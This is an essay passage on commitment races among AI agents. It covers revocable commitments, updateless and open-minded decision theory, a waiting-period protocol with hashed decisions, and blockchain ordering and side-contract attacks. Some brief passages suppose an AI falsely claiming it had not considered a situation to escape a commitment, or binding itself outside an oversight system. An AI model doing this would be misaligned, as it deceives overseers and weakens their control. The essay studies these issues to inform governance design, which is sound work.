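If Yudkowsky is right about capable agents, the case for keeping commitments revocable applies only to immature agents, which might lock in a demand before they have worked out a policy like his. A developer could then stop requiring revocability once its agents had matured, although someone would have to judge when that was. If DiGiovanni and Soto are right, even a highly capable agent might commit to a stubborn demand, so the case for revocability would still apply to mature agents.

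Requiring AI agents' commitments to stay revocable could do harm, because a firm policy of refusing unfair offers is itself a commitment. When a responder rolls dice to decide and the roll calls for refusing $4, it would be $4 better off ignoring the roll. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-person account of trying the policy at work. The employee told a manager how likely they were to stay in the job after each possible performance rating, from 100 percent for the best to 50 percent for the worst. The rating was average, which meant a 90 percent chance of staying, and the employee rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't see the roll, so if it had meant leaving, only the employee's resolve would have enforced it.

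Suppose that an agent follows Yudkowsky's policy, but a human overseer reverses half of its refusals because even $1 is better than nothing. A demand for $9 then succeeds seven times in nine instead of five, and it earns the proposer $7 on average. The agent could compensate by refusing eight times in nine. But if the overseer reverses more than five refusals in nine, the agent can't make the demand unprofitable even by refusing every time. Other agents would suffer too if proposers couldn't tell which responders had a lenient overseer.

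Reopening a failed deal has much the same effect. As a commenter on Samin's post pointed out, a proposer can demand $9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an even split. The proposer then averages about $7 and the responder about $3, so refusal deters greedy demands only if it is final. But a proposer may have an honest reason for a second offer, such as having tried its alternative and found it worse than expected, and the responder often can't tell whether the reason is honest. Samin suggested haggling until the other side has made its best offer and only then letting chance decide whether to refuse it, but that refusal must still be final.

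A mandate could exempt refusals if its drafters could define them. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) raises the problem that a responder seems to be making a threat when it promises to leave both players with nothing unless it gets $5. Some replies proposed counting only demands for more than a fair share as threats, and others proposed that whether something is a threat depends on what would have happened by default. Game theory alone may not determine what is fair or what the default is.

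A more workable exemption might cover commitments to walk away from a deal but not commitments to inflict further harm. Refusing in the Ultimatum Game leaves the proposer with what it had before, and Yudkowsky rejected retaliating by attacking what the other side values. Overseers could then still call off an AI that had promised all-out war over 5 percent of a pie. The exemption would be of little use in Chicken, where nobody can walk away and a driver who refuses to be bullied drives straight on, just as the bully does.

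## An updateless agent that discovers a possibility it had missed

A policy of refusing unfair demands deters them only if the agent still refuses when a demand arrives and giving in would serve it better. An updateless agent would refuse without an external commitment device, because it keeps to the policy that looked best at the outset. Some people who discuss conflict between AIs have concluded that such agents would not race to commit first, because an updateless agent that has decided not to give way can safely learn of another agent's commitment.

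A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how updateless agents reason. Someone trustworthy tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses because it would gain nothing by paying, while an updateless agent pays because that was the better policy before the toss. The same reasoning leads it to refuse blackmail.

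### Choosing what to learn

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argued that this only moves the race to an earlier stage. Which policy looks best at the outset depends on what the agent believes then, so the agent must decide how much to learn before fixing its policy. More thought would usually lead to a better policy. But, as in Kokotajlo's original argument, an agent that is still thinking may discover another agent's demand and adapt to it, so it has a reason to fix its policy early.

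This can go wrong in the game of Chicken, where two drivers each get 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −5 for a crash. Suppose an agent expects that if it keeps thinking, the other will commit first and it will have to swerve. It will then prefer to commit now if it believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If two agents both start with an estimate of 70 percent, both will commit and they will crash, even if another hour of thought would have warned them. Each has done what was best by its initial beliefs. Soto quotes the decision theorist Abram Demski, who said two such agents are in a race "to make the most uninformed decision".

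Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, since they can learn anything they like and then react as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his description of them as scared to learn had been a caricature. But he thought they still faced a similar choice. Before an agent has a piece of information, it must decide whether its actions may depend on it. Allowing this lets the agent adapt to a stubborn opponent, but others can exploit its willingness to adapt. Ruling it out prevents that exploitation, but may lead to a conflict that harms both sides. Agents with different starting beliefs will make different decisions about which information to use. An agent can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

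One commenter suggested that the natural line is to let an agent change its policy in response to calculations but not in response to observations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would sometimes lose out. Soto doubted that every other agent would refrain from exploiting it, and pointed out that some might have made their commitments before they came across the idea.

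Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Making a Go program smarter helps it beat humans, but doesn't help it beat a copy that is equally smart. He thinks reaching agreements without waste is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at finding ways to take a little more. This seems a valid objection to the claim that updatelessness is enough to prevent races, but it isn't evidence that agents would often commit too early. Soto himself thinks nearly all deliberation is probably safe.

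### Mistakes made in ignorance

An agent that commits to a policy early may have the probabilities wrong, and it may also have overlooked a possibility. Kokotajlo writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that he resolved to be updateless from then on when he first learned about updatelessness. He later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) asks what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its original commitment. The paper distinguishes this awareness growth from ordinary learning. When a board game player who knows the rules sees an opponent's move, they learn which of several known possibilities is true. If they discover halfway through that the game has another rule, they have to rethink what was possible.

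If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true, the usual method of updating probabilities will never lead it to give any probability to a third possibility, Z. When the agent discovers Z, it needs new starting beliefs that include Z, and it then has to decide whether its old policy still binds it.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, and either swerves or "dares" (drives straight on). Alice sees its move and then makes her own. Before it moves, the predictor works out exactly how Alice would respond to each option, and it chooses whichever is better for itself. It therefore dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare regardless.

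Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, which is her best outcome. She gets −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy against this predictor is always to dare, since the predictor foresees it and swerves.

Suppose there are also "crazy" predictors, which dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Let p be the probability that she is facing one. If she always dares, she gets 0 from a normal predictor and −10 from a crazy one, for an average of −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds will dare and she always gets −1. So she should swerve if p is above 1/10.

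"Crazy" predictors here include those that dare by mistake or because they wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. Macé and colleagues think a more realistic case would be a counterpart that committed because of a view of fairness Alice has never thought of. Either of Kokotajlo's two AIs would look crazy to the other in this sense.

At first, Alice has no idea that there are crazy predictors, which dare no matter what. She commits to always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve. When it dares instead, she realises that some predictors might be crazy, and she still has time to swerve.

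If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan, so here she dares. This isn't always possible, because a newly discovered rule may forbid the action she had planned.

If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Suppose she thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely. Daring would then have been worth −5 on average and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have expected only one predictor in 20 to be crazy, daring would have been worth −0.5 on average, so she dares.

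An *unexploitable* agent revises its plan like an open-minded one, except when revising would let an opponent profit from having made it aware of something. It would still change its plan if it discovered a new rule that no opponent could exploit. But in this game a normal predictor would profit from Alice's change of mind, so she dares.

The table compares these three with an agent that gives way whenever the predictor dares. The payoffs are averages calculated using Alice's revised beliefs.

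| Type of agent | Half of predictors are crazy | One in 20 is crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −5 | −0.5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −0.5 |
| Unexploitable | −5 | −0.5 |

The open-minded agent does at least as well as the others in both columns, and it swerves only sometimes. Once the predictor has dared, Alice loses 1 by swerving and 10 by daring, so a narrow consequentialist will always swerve. The open-minded Alice uses the dare only to add a possibility to her starting beliefs, not as evidence about which kind of predictor she faces. If that possibility should have seemed unlikely, she carries out her original plan and risks the crash.

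### Why Alice can't have both

The averages in the table don't show that a normal predictor can exploit Alice's openness to new possibilities. When Alice thinks half of predictors are crazy, a normal predictor can foresee that she will swerve once the idea of crazy predictors occurs to her, so it dares in order to make her think of them. She gets −1 against this predictor, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

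Both kinds of predictor dare, and she can't tell them apart, so she has to respond to both in the same way. Swerving lets normal predictors take advantage of her, but daring makes her crash into the crazy ones, and daring is worse on average when more than a tenth of predictors are crazy. The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can bring a fact to an agent's attention, and the resulting change of mind benefits that opponent but is still what the agent would have wanted across all the opponents it might have met.

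Randomising, as Yudkowsky recommends for unfair demands, would reduce the conflict. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's and it can't predict the outcome of her randomising. Daring back slightly more than one time in ten is then enough to make a normal predictor swerve. She loses about 1.9 on average against a crazy one, so this policy beats always swerving unless more than about 53 percent of predictors are crazy. Above that level, she again has to choose between avoiding exploitation and doing well on average.

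Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent and think the unexploitable one puts too much weight on not being exploited. If Alice accepts her revised beliefs, she should conclude that always daring was a bad policy from the start and that swerving is better, even though it sometimes lets a normal predictor win. If she had known about crazy predictors all along, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too.

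A commenter on the post objected that any ability to revoke a commitment gives up value, because an opponent who would have yielded to a firm commitment will now dare. The commenter argued that if Alice thought some opponents might not yield, she should have allowed for that when she committed. A co-author agreed that she should set aside some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and that this might have stopped her from committing. But when she discovered one of those possibilities, she would still have to choose whether to judge her commitment by what she used to be aware of or by what she is aware of now.

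### Opponents who choose what the agent discovers

Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again. If open-minded agents revise their starting beliefs whenever they become aware of something new, others can influence them by doing something new. An agent could adopt an outlandish commitment that nobody had thought of. When the others learned of it, they would add it to their starting beliefs, conclude that they should have planned to give way to it, and then give way. Agents would then race to make such commitments. He imagined someone threatening an open-minded agent, knowing that it wouldn't update on the threat but that its awareness would grow and it would give in.

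One of the authors replied that this gives opponents an incentive only to tell an agent about things it would have wanted to know from the beginning, and that the agent ends up no worse off than if it had always been fully aware. Kokotajlo objected that an agent known to give in to threats might also say that it would have planned to give in had it expected them, and that this doesn't make it any less exploitable. The author then distinguished being sure from the start that a counterpart would dare from being aware that it might. Only awareness of the possibility matters to the open-minded Alice, and it leads her to swerve only if the counterpart is likely enough to dare.

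Kokotajlo acknowledged that someone's reconstructed starting beliefs might be harder to influence than their current ones. A familiar kind of threat wouldn't change the starting beliefs at all. He was sure this didn't solve the whole problem, but found it plausible that open-minded agents would do better than narrow consequentialists.

How much protection it gives depends on how an agent sets its new starting beliefs, which Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open. In principle, a predictor that dares can make Alice aware of crazy predictors without persuading her that they are common. But suppose she assigns equal probability to every hypothesis she can think of. With one normal type and one crazy type, the crazy type gets 1/2 and she swerves. If she had sorted normal predictors into ten types, the crazy type would get only 1/11 and she would dare. An opponent could try to influence both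 which possibilities she considers and how she divides them up.

A popular rule for awareness growth, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. It doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility, which Alice needs. Critics of the rule also point out that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities.

Kokotajlo had raised a related difficulty in the discussion of his own essay. To work out what it should have committed to, an agent has to imagine its earlier self with only some of its present knowledge. If it includes too much, the earlier self will know that threats are likely and plan to give in, so others will bully the agent. With too little, the agent will stand by commitments that now look stupid. He had heard of several ways to decide which knowledge to include, but as he recalled, each failed in its own way.

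The best defense of open-mindedness is probably that it makes it safer to keep thinking. An agent that will later judge its commitments by what it should have known has less to lose by thinking, and less reason to get everything right at the start. But opponents can still exploit some of the things it thinks of, so it still has some incentive to commit early.

### Demski's lizards

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) supports revising commitments for a different reason. Demski argues that an agent that strictly follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may never learn from experience.

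He imagines a version of counterfactual mugging in which the stranger returns every week about the same coin toss. Each time, the stranger asks for $100 and explains that if the toss had gone the other way, he would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid. If paying once is right, so is paying every week. After ten years, the agent has paid $52,000 for the sake of a world it knew all along was not the real one.

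In another example, the agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to find itself on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to act on what they have learned, as ordinary agents do. An updateless agent with these beliefs will turn down the stranger's offer on Earth because that policy would be rewarded in Lizard World, even though it knows it is not there. Few agents would give Lizard World such a high probability, but an agent has to begin with some belief in many strange possibilities to be able to learn about an unfamiliar world. Demski worries that these possibilities will go on influencing a strictly updateless agent.

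As one remedy, Demski considers a rule that an agent may ignore any given fact for a while but must eventually take it into account. The agent could then keep paying the stranger for some time, but not forever. Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires this. In a commitment race, the rule would also let an opponent who can wait long enough exploit the agent, by making a demand and waiting for the agent to act on the fact that the opponent is committed.

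Demski also sketches a compromise in which the version of the agent that pays and the version that benefits bargain with each other. In what he presents only as a toy calculation, an agent with $500 expects five visits. If the two versions divide the gains by the Nash bargaining solution, the agent pays twice and then stops, which keeps some of the benefit of commitment and limits the loss to $200.

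Demski's most general argument is that we don't know what our own starting beliefs should be. Suppose we wanted to build an updateless AI that used human starting beliefs, and had narrowed them down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and change its beliefs accordingly. He thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which starting beliefs to use. An agent that treats its starting beliefs as provisional has good reason to revisit the commitments it based on them.

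Demski's first remedy goes further than the 2023 proposal, in which an agent revises its starting beliefs only when it becomes aware of something new or finds better principles for setting them. Under Demski's remedy, the agent would eventually revise them in response to ordinary facts too.

In the discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Soto replied that there is no general way to tell safe revisions from unsafe ones, because someone might punish an agent for reconsidering its starting beliefs. Demski was willing to assume that no one would, as long as the resulting theory still worked reasonably well if someone did. He thought an agent could hold firm in some cases and learn in others. Soto answered that the agent would still have to choose between the two in each case, and that it would be more useful to study which revisions are safe for agents in our actual world. Soto's suggestion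 looks more practical for designing rules for AI agents, since the rules only have to work against the opponents these agents are likely to meet.

### Revocability inside the agent's own reasoning

An open-minded agent's commitments are in a sense revocable, because the way it makes decisions lets it correct commitments it made in ignorance. However, opponents can sometimes exploit its willingness to reconsider.

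The correction could greatly benefit the two AIs that fight over 5 percent of a pie. Suppose A committed to the Nash share without having thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, then meets B, which insists on that solution. If A's policy is to insist, it gets 0.667 from counterparts that yield and nothing from those that don't. If its policy is to give way, it gets 0.618 from everyone. A should therefore give way if it ought to have expected more than about 7 percent of counterparts to hold out as B does. If a war would also harm A as much as getting the whole pie would benefit it, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

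This kind of revocability is narrower than a right to withdraw at any time. An open-minded agent still refuses the kinds of threats it foresaw when it chose its policy, and it still keeps its promises in the circumstances it foresaw. Others can therefore rely on it more than on an agent that can withdraw at any time, though not completely.

An open-minded agent can choose only among policies that fit what it has already done. If Alice had thrown out her steering wheel, discovering the possibility of crazy predictors would not have helped her, and the same goes for an AI that has signed a smart contract nobody can cancel. Open-mindedness therefore has to come with some restriction on outside commitment devices.

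The agent might also decide to stop being open-minded, and Macé and colleagues give three reasons why it might want to. A fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may fear coming to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or others may treat it better if its policy is fixed. The last reason is the original incentive to race, because a fixed policy can be easier for others to predict and so more effective as a commitment. A waiting period or another rule imposed from outside would not depend in the same way on the agent's continued agreement.

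Human overseers could apply the open-minded agent's test and release an AI only from commitments it had made without conceiving of its current situation. They would need a record of what the AI had considered when it made each commitment. Without one, an AI that wanted to escape an inconvenient commitment could always claim that it had not considered the situation.

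## A waiting period before any commitment binds

A waiting period would have given Schelling's two letter-writers time to withdraw, but it would not have settled which of them should. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, an online essay that builds on Kokotajlo's, combines a delay with rules that usually make the later party give way. The name refers to a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, who then has a last chance to catch it.

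The protocol needs a shared system on which agents publish their commitments, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a service run by a powerful international body. The system has to establish when each agent published, and committing there has to be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. It has four rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after publication, and binds only at the end of it.
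2. Before that deadline, the agent sends the system its final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in a form that nobody can read. It reveals the decision after the deadline.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own deadline comes later.
4. An agent with a later deadline may offer an earlier one the option of depending on its decision. The earlier agent may refuse.

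The second rule relies on a hash function, which turns any message into a short string of characters. The same message always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the message. An opponent could still hash "keep" and "withdraw" and see which result matches, so the agent adds random characters, known as salt, to its decision before hashing it. After the deadline, the agent publishes the decision and the salt, and the system hashes them again to check that the result matches the earlier string. Canidio and Danos analyse this technique, called commit-reveal, as a defence against front-running.

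### Alice and Bob

The essay uses a game of Chicken in which each driver gets a payoff of −100 if they crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves gets −20 because the car ends up in a shrubbery. The drivers are three minutes from a collision, and commitments stay tentative for one minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to drive on. |
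| 0:02 | Bob hasn't yet seen it, and publishes the same commitment. |
| 0:53 | Bob sends a hash of his decision, which is to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment. |
| 0:55 | Alice sends a hash of her decision to keep it. |
| 1:01 | Alice's deadline passes. |
| 1:02 | Bob's deadline passes. |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. Her commitment binds, Bob's lapses, and he later swerves. |

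If both commitments had been irrevocable, the crash would have been certain after two seconds. Instead, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20.

Bob could have gambled on Alice losing her nerve. The table shows his payoff from each decision he could have sent.

| Bob's decision | Alice keeps her commitment | Alice withdraws and swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on regardless | −100 | 10 |
| Swerve regardless | −20 | −20 |
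| Withdraw only if Alice keeps hers | −20 | 10 |

Once Alice's decision is fixed, the conditional decision in the last row does at least as well for Bob as either alternative. Driving on regardless does no better if she withdraws, and leaves him 80 worse off if she doesn't. Such recklessness can help him only if it changes what Alice decides. If she would certainly stand firm against a cautious Bob, being reckless helps him only if it has a more than 73 percent chance of frightening her into withdrawing. She should withdraw only if she thinks he is more than 27 percent likely to be reckless, and the hash stops him from showing her his decision.

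The protocol also does better than ordinary Chicken, in which neither driver can commit. With these payoffs, two similar drivers would each drive on 27 percent of the time in equilibrium, crash about 7 percent of the time, and average −20. Under the first three rules, if both play as Alice and Bob did and are equally likely to be first, they never crash and average −5.

### The races that the rules prevent

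If agents could end the tentative period early, Alice would do so at once to make her commitment credible, and Bob would try to do so first. So the first rule makes the period compulsory and equally long for everyone.

If agents could read each other's decisions, they would race to send them. Bob could send "drive on regardless" a second after publishing, and Alice, who could still withdraw, would do so. Hashing prevents this unless Bob shows Alice both his decision and the salt. The protocol therefore lets anyone who knows a decision before its deadline cancel the commitment. If Bob proves to Alice that he will drive on, she can cancel his commitment and keep her own. If he tells her his decision without giving her the salt, she can't check whether it's true.

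Even the timing of a hash could reveal an agent's decision. An agent that sends one immediately after publishing has probably decided not to withdraw, so agents might race to send their hashes. The protocol's designer suggests refusing hashes until part of the tentative period has passed.

The designer also considered a version without hashes, in which each agent decides only when its deadline arrives and must quote a random number the system generates at that moment. But Bob might then drive on regardless, hoping that news of his decision would reach Alice in time to sway her. To prevent that, the system would have to wait for Alice's decision before generating Bob's number. On a busy network where any two commitments might clash, every agent would have to wait for the one before it.

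The third rule lets Bob respond to Alice but not the reverse. If both could respond, each might send "withdraw if the other keeps", and neither decision could be settled before the other. Alice could also make much more elaborate threats. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. If the prime minister could commit before any enemy and make the commitment depend on the enemies' own orders, Britain could announce that it would order no retaliation if they ordered none, but would otherwise attack first, and the enemies would comply.

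That outcome is peaceful, but the same device can be used for extortion. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a market in which the first vendor to deploy such a contract sells at full price and leaves the buyer with no gain. The third rule prevents such threats within the system, because Alice's decision can't depend on Bob's unless he allows it.

### A better bargain

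Alice and Bob chose their commitments in a hurry, and they can do better than the 10 and −20 those commitments would give them. At 0:37, Bob thinks of a plan in which they both stop, he publicly declares Alice the braver driver, and he pays her 1. Alice would get 11 and Bob −1. But Alice has to decide by 1:01 whether to withdraw her commitment, and Bob's new commitment doesn't bind until 1:37. If she simply withdrew, Bob could drop the plan and drive on, and she would have to swerve.

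The fourth rule solves this problem. Bob lets Alice's decision depend on his, and at 0:55 she sends a hash of "withdraw if Bob goes through with his offer". At 1:31 Bob sends a hash of his decision to go through with it, and he reveals the decision at 1:39. Both then stop. Bob has no reason to back out, because Alice's commitment to drive on would then stand and he would lose 20 instead of 1.

Bob gives way because Alice can't adapt to him, which is why it matters that she can refuse an extra option. If he could force the option on her, she couldn't prove that she hadn't used it, since her decision is hashed. Bob might then drive on, hoping she had arranged to withdraw. The advantage could pass to whoever committed last, and agents would start delaying their commitments.

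Her right to refuse also gives her bargaining power. The plan is worth 20 more in total than the outcome it replaces, and Bob has offered her only 1 of that 20. An even split would bring her payoff to 20 and his to −10. If she holds out for more until it is too late for Bob to make another offer, they lose the improvement. The designer would therefore set a cutoff for new offers and a short wait before anyone may reject one, so that both sides know which offer is the last. A failed negotiation needn't lead to a crash, because the first three rules still give Bob a reason to swerve.

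Chains of such offers could delay a result indefinitely, or the offers could depend on one another in a circle. The designer proposes a fix for simple circles but isn't sure it works for more complicated ones.

### The remaining race

The protocol is meant to leave only the race to publish first. In the example, publishing first is worth 30 to each driver before any bargain, so both would be willing to spend a lot on speed.

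Traders already do this on blockchains that process transactions in order of arrival. They send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one arrives in time, and pay fees for the copies that fail. In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu (2025) studied Arbitrum, one such network, after it began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, with a new auction for each minute. Duplicate transactions fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose, compared with similar networks. Traders without the head start failed more often when several were after the same opportunity.

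An auction would make Alice and Bob compete with money instead of speed. But each would bid up to 30 for first place, so the winner would end up no better off than the loser unless the platform returned some of the money. Drawing lots among all commitments published in the same minute would avoid this cost, provided that agents couldn't enter repeatedly under different names.

In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, players can change their minds as often as they like but incur a penalty each time. With two players and two actions, the game has a single equilibrium, which doesn't depend on who moves first. A system that penalized agents for switching might therefore give them less reason to hurry than one that ranks commitments by time of publication.

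It may also be hard to establish who published first. Some blockchain designs use a committee of computers, each of which reports the order in which it received messages. *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering* (Feng, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack by someone who controls some of these computers. The attacker sees a message arrive and sends copies of a response from many places at once. Different copies reach different computers before the original message does, so the combined reports put the response first.

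In simulations with 101 computers and measured internet delays, the response overtook the original in 79 percent of cases with one set of measurements and 90 percent with another. Feng and colleagues proved that, in their model, no rule based only on order of receipt can always prevent this while protecting whoever submitted first. Their remedy roughly halved the attack's success rate in tests. If Bob could overtake Alice this way, he would get the 10 and she would be expected to swerve.

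### Committing somewhere else

A commenter on the essay objected that Alice would prefer a real commitment to one that Bob might talk her out of. Another replied that Bob can't force her to withdraw. She knows her decision becomes final before his, so she will nearly always keep her commitment. The waiting period mainly helps Bob, who committed only because the news of Alice's commitment hadn't reached him. The first commenter was unconvinced and said Alice would bind herself outside the system if the rules threatened her advantage.

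The designer conceded that committing elsewhere may be too easy, and that making the shared system the obvious place to commit would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". In the example, suppose Alice can bind herself elsewhere at once, and Bob will see it and swerve. She gets 10 minus whatever she loses by committing outside the system, compared with an average of −5 if she uses the system and is equally likely to be first or second. That loss has to exceed 15 to deter her, or 30 if she is sure she would be second. If she can expect a bargain like the one above, these figures fall to 5 and 11, so better bargains inside the system also make committing elsewhere less tempting.

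The waiting period could even help an agent that evades it. Suppose Bob sees at 0:30 that he is second. If he binds himself irrevocably outside the system and shows Alice that he has, she still has half a minute to withdraw, and will do so to avoid a crash. Under the old rules she would already have been bound. Like other one-sided forms of revocability, a waiting period that applies only to Alice prevents the crash but puts her at a disadvantage.

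*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that outside contracts can undermine a system that looks safe when studied alone. One example is a smart contract that holds a buyer's payment and both sides' deposits until a sale is complete. Its designers had proved that honest trading was the best strategy. But a seller who first deploys a separate contract can threaten not to deliver unless the buyer falsely disputes the delivery and loses the deposit. A similar contract that sends disputes to an outside arbiter withstands this attack.

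The Boomerang protocol would need the same kind of test, with agents free to sign other contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach found an efficient test for two players who can see every earlier move, but proved that the general problem is intractable. A system with many agents and hidden decisions would be much harder to check.

### Proxies and predictable agents

Bob could also get round the hash by using a proxy. He publicly says he will drive on, then gives the proxy his private key, the secret code that authorises messages in his name. The proxy adds the salt, hashes the decision and sends it. If the proxy is known to be reliable and never reveals the salt, Alice can believe Bob but can't cancel his commitment. The designer raised this problem but didn't solve it.

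The proxy could be a machine. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes secure hardware that holds a key and lets even its owner sign only certain messages. A voter could use it to sell her vote, because the buyer would know that she could sign a ballot for only one candidate. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform that breaks the usual assumption that a single person or organisation controls each key.

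Kelkar and colleagues propose making users prove that they have unrestricted use of their keys. In one version, the user must solve a puzzle in a limited time with bitcoin-mining hardware. This hardware accepts only unencrypted input, so solving the puzzle is very likely to reveal the key to the user. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the computation by requiring the steps to run one after another, which could allow honest users to manage with standard hardware.

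In Boomerang, such a proof would show only that Bob was able to sign a different decision. Alice would doubt his public statement only if the system also let him replace his hash until his deadline, one second after hers.

None of this helps if Alice can predict Bob's decision from what she knows about him. The commenter who defended the protocol made an exception for when Bob is verifiably updateless and Alice isn't. If she can inspect his program and see that he never gives way, hashing his decision doesn't hide it from her. This could be a worse problem for AI agents than for people, at least if agents become able to read one another's code reliably.

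Reputation makes people predictable too. Bob might drive on so that future opponents expect him to do it again. He loses 80 if Alice stands firm, but gains 30 each time a later opponent withdraws because of his reputation, so three such wins would outweigh one crash. A driver who dies in the crash can't benefit from his reputation, but an AI agent can survive a failed deal. The designer considered making all agents anonymous, but that would destroy good reputations as well. The designer also considered erasing the identities of reckless agents, but others would then suspect any agent with a new identity of having been reckless before.

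### Clashes that come to light too late

The protocol suits agents that commit within moments of each other and soon discover that their commitments conflict. Kokotajlo's two AIs discover their conflict many years later, long after even a one-year waiting period would have ended. If both had published their commitments on the same system, the second AI could have made its decision depend on the first's, but only if it had recognised that their two definitions of bullying might one day lead to a war.

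A longer waiting period gives agents more time to notice such problems but also delays every useful promise. If the period outlasts the time left before a collision, no commitment binds in time and the drivers are playing ordinary Chicken again.

### What one developer could do

A waiting-period mandate needs a trusted record of who committed first. The delay has to be long enough for agents to discover a clash, but short enough that commitments bind by the time they are needed. Final decisions have to stay secret, even from anyone who could vouch for them. Most importantly, agents that might clash have to use the same system, and committing outside it has to leave them worse off.

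A company that runs a marketplace could meet many of these conditions within it by requiring every agent to commit through its system, though it would still have to stop agents from signing contracts elsewhere. A developer whose agents negotiate with other companies' agents could not do this alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an "arms race" in commitments among assistants from different providers, because those that can commit more credibly are more likely to get their way. A provider that imposed a waiting period on its own assistants would put them at a disadvantage.

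The designer suggests starting with a handful of the most important players and then having participants penalise outside commitments. Smart contracts would be easier to penalise than commitments that rest on reputation, because it is clearer when someone has made a smart contract. But imposing penalties burdens whoever does it, and each participant would prefer to leave it to the others. The designer also thinks agreement would be easier to reach early, before agents know who will have the advantage.

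The internet's history suggests that even an obvious improvement can spread slowly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks but doesn't verify the routes they advertise. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes. With shared protocols like this, switching may help only once enough others have switched.

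A developer acting alone could still have its agents make each commitment on the condition that it lapses if someone else turns out to have committed first. The designer notes that this can be enough in a game as simple as Chicken. This condition would save Bob from the crash even if Alice's developer had no such rule, as long as he learned in time that she had committed first. In more complicated disputes, his developer would have to know in advance which commitments might clash with his.

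## Two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent

A developer can prevent some conflicts by making its agents drop their commitments whenever another party committed first, but any counterpart that learns of this rule can exploit it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda discusses this problem with an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can create a successor that will demand 60 percent of it and accept nothing less, but needs time to verify what the other has done. If both create their successors during this delay, they find out too late that the demands add up to 120 percent.

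One fix is for each AI to demand 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it accepts what is left. The Center doubts that this would always work. An AI might reason that others will demand more if they can see it will back down when demands clash, so it should stick to an unconditional commitment.

Suppose A is choosing between these two policies, and a clash leaves both AIs with nothing. B may have already locked in 60 percent, or it may read A's policy before choosing its demand. If B reads the policy, it settles for 40 percent when A would never withdraw, but demands 95 percent when A would withdraw. The table gives A's percentage of the resource.

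| A's policy | B has already locked in 60 | B reads A's policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Never withdraw | 0 | 60 |
| Withdraw if the demands clash | 40 | 5 |

A does better by never withdrawing its demand unless it thinks B is more than 58 percent likely to have locked in its own already. If both AIs put that chance at 50 percent, both commit unconditionally and get nothing. The threshold falls to 28 percent if each AI would also lose the value of the whole resource in a clash. AIs facing a ruinous war therefore have more reason to keep their commitments revocable.

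This objection is strongest against an AI that makes only its own commitments revocable. If a mandate covers B as well, B can't lock in its demand for 95 percent, and A is free to refuse it. Even then, easy withdrawal might encourage both AIs to ask for more. Suppose that after a clash each AI can insist or settle. If both settle, they split the resource evenly, and if both insist, they get nothing. In equilibrium, they end up with nothing 4 percent of the time if each demanded 60 percent, and 36 percent of the time if each demanded 80 percent. That is still much better than always getting nothing, but larger demands could cancel much of the benefit of revocability.

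### Making conflict cheaper

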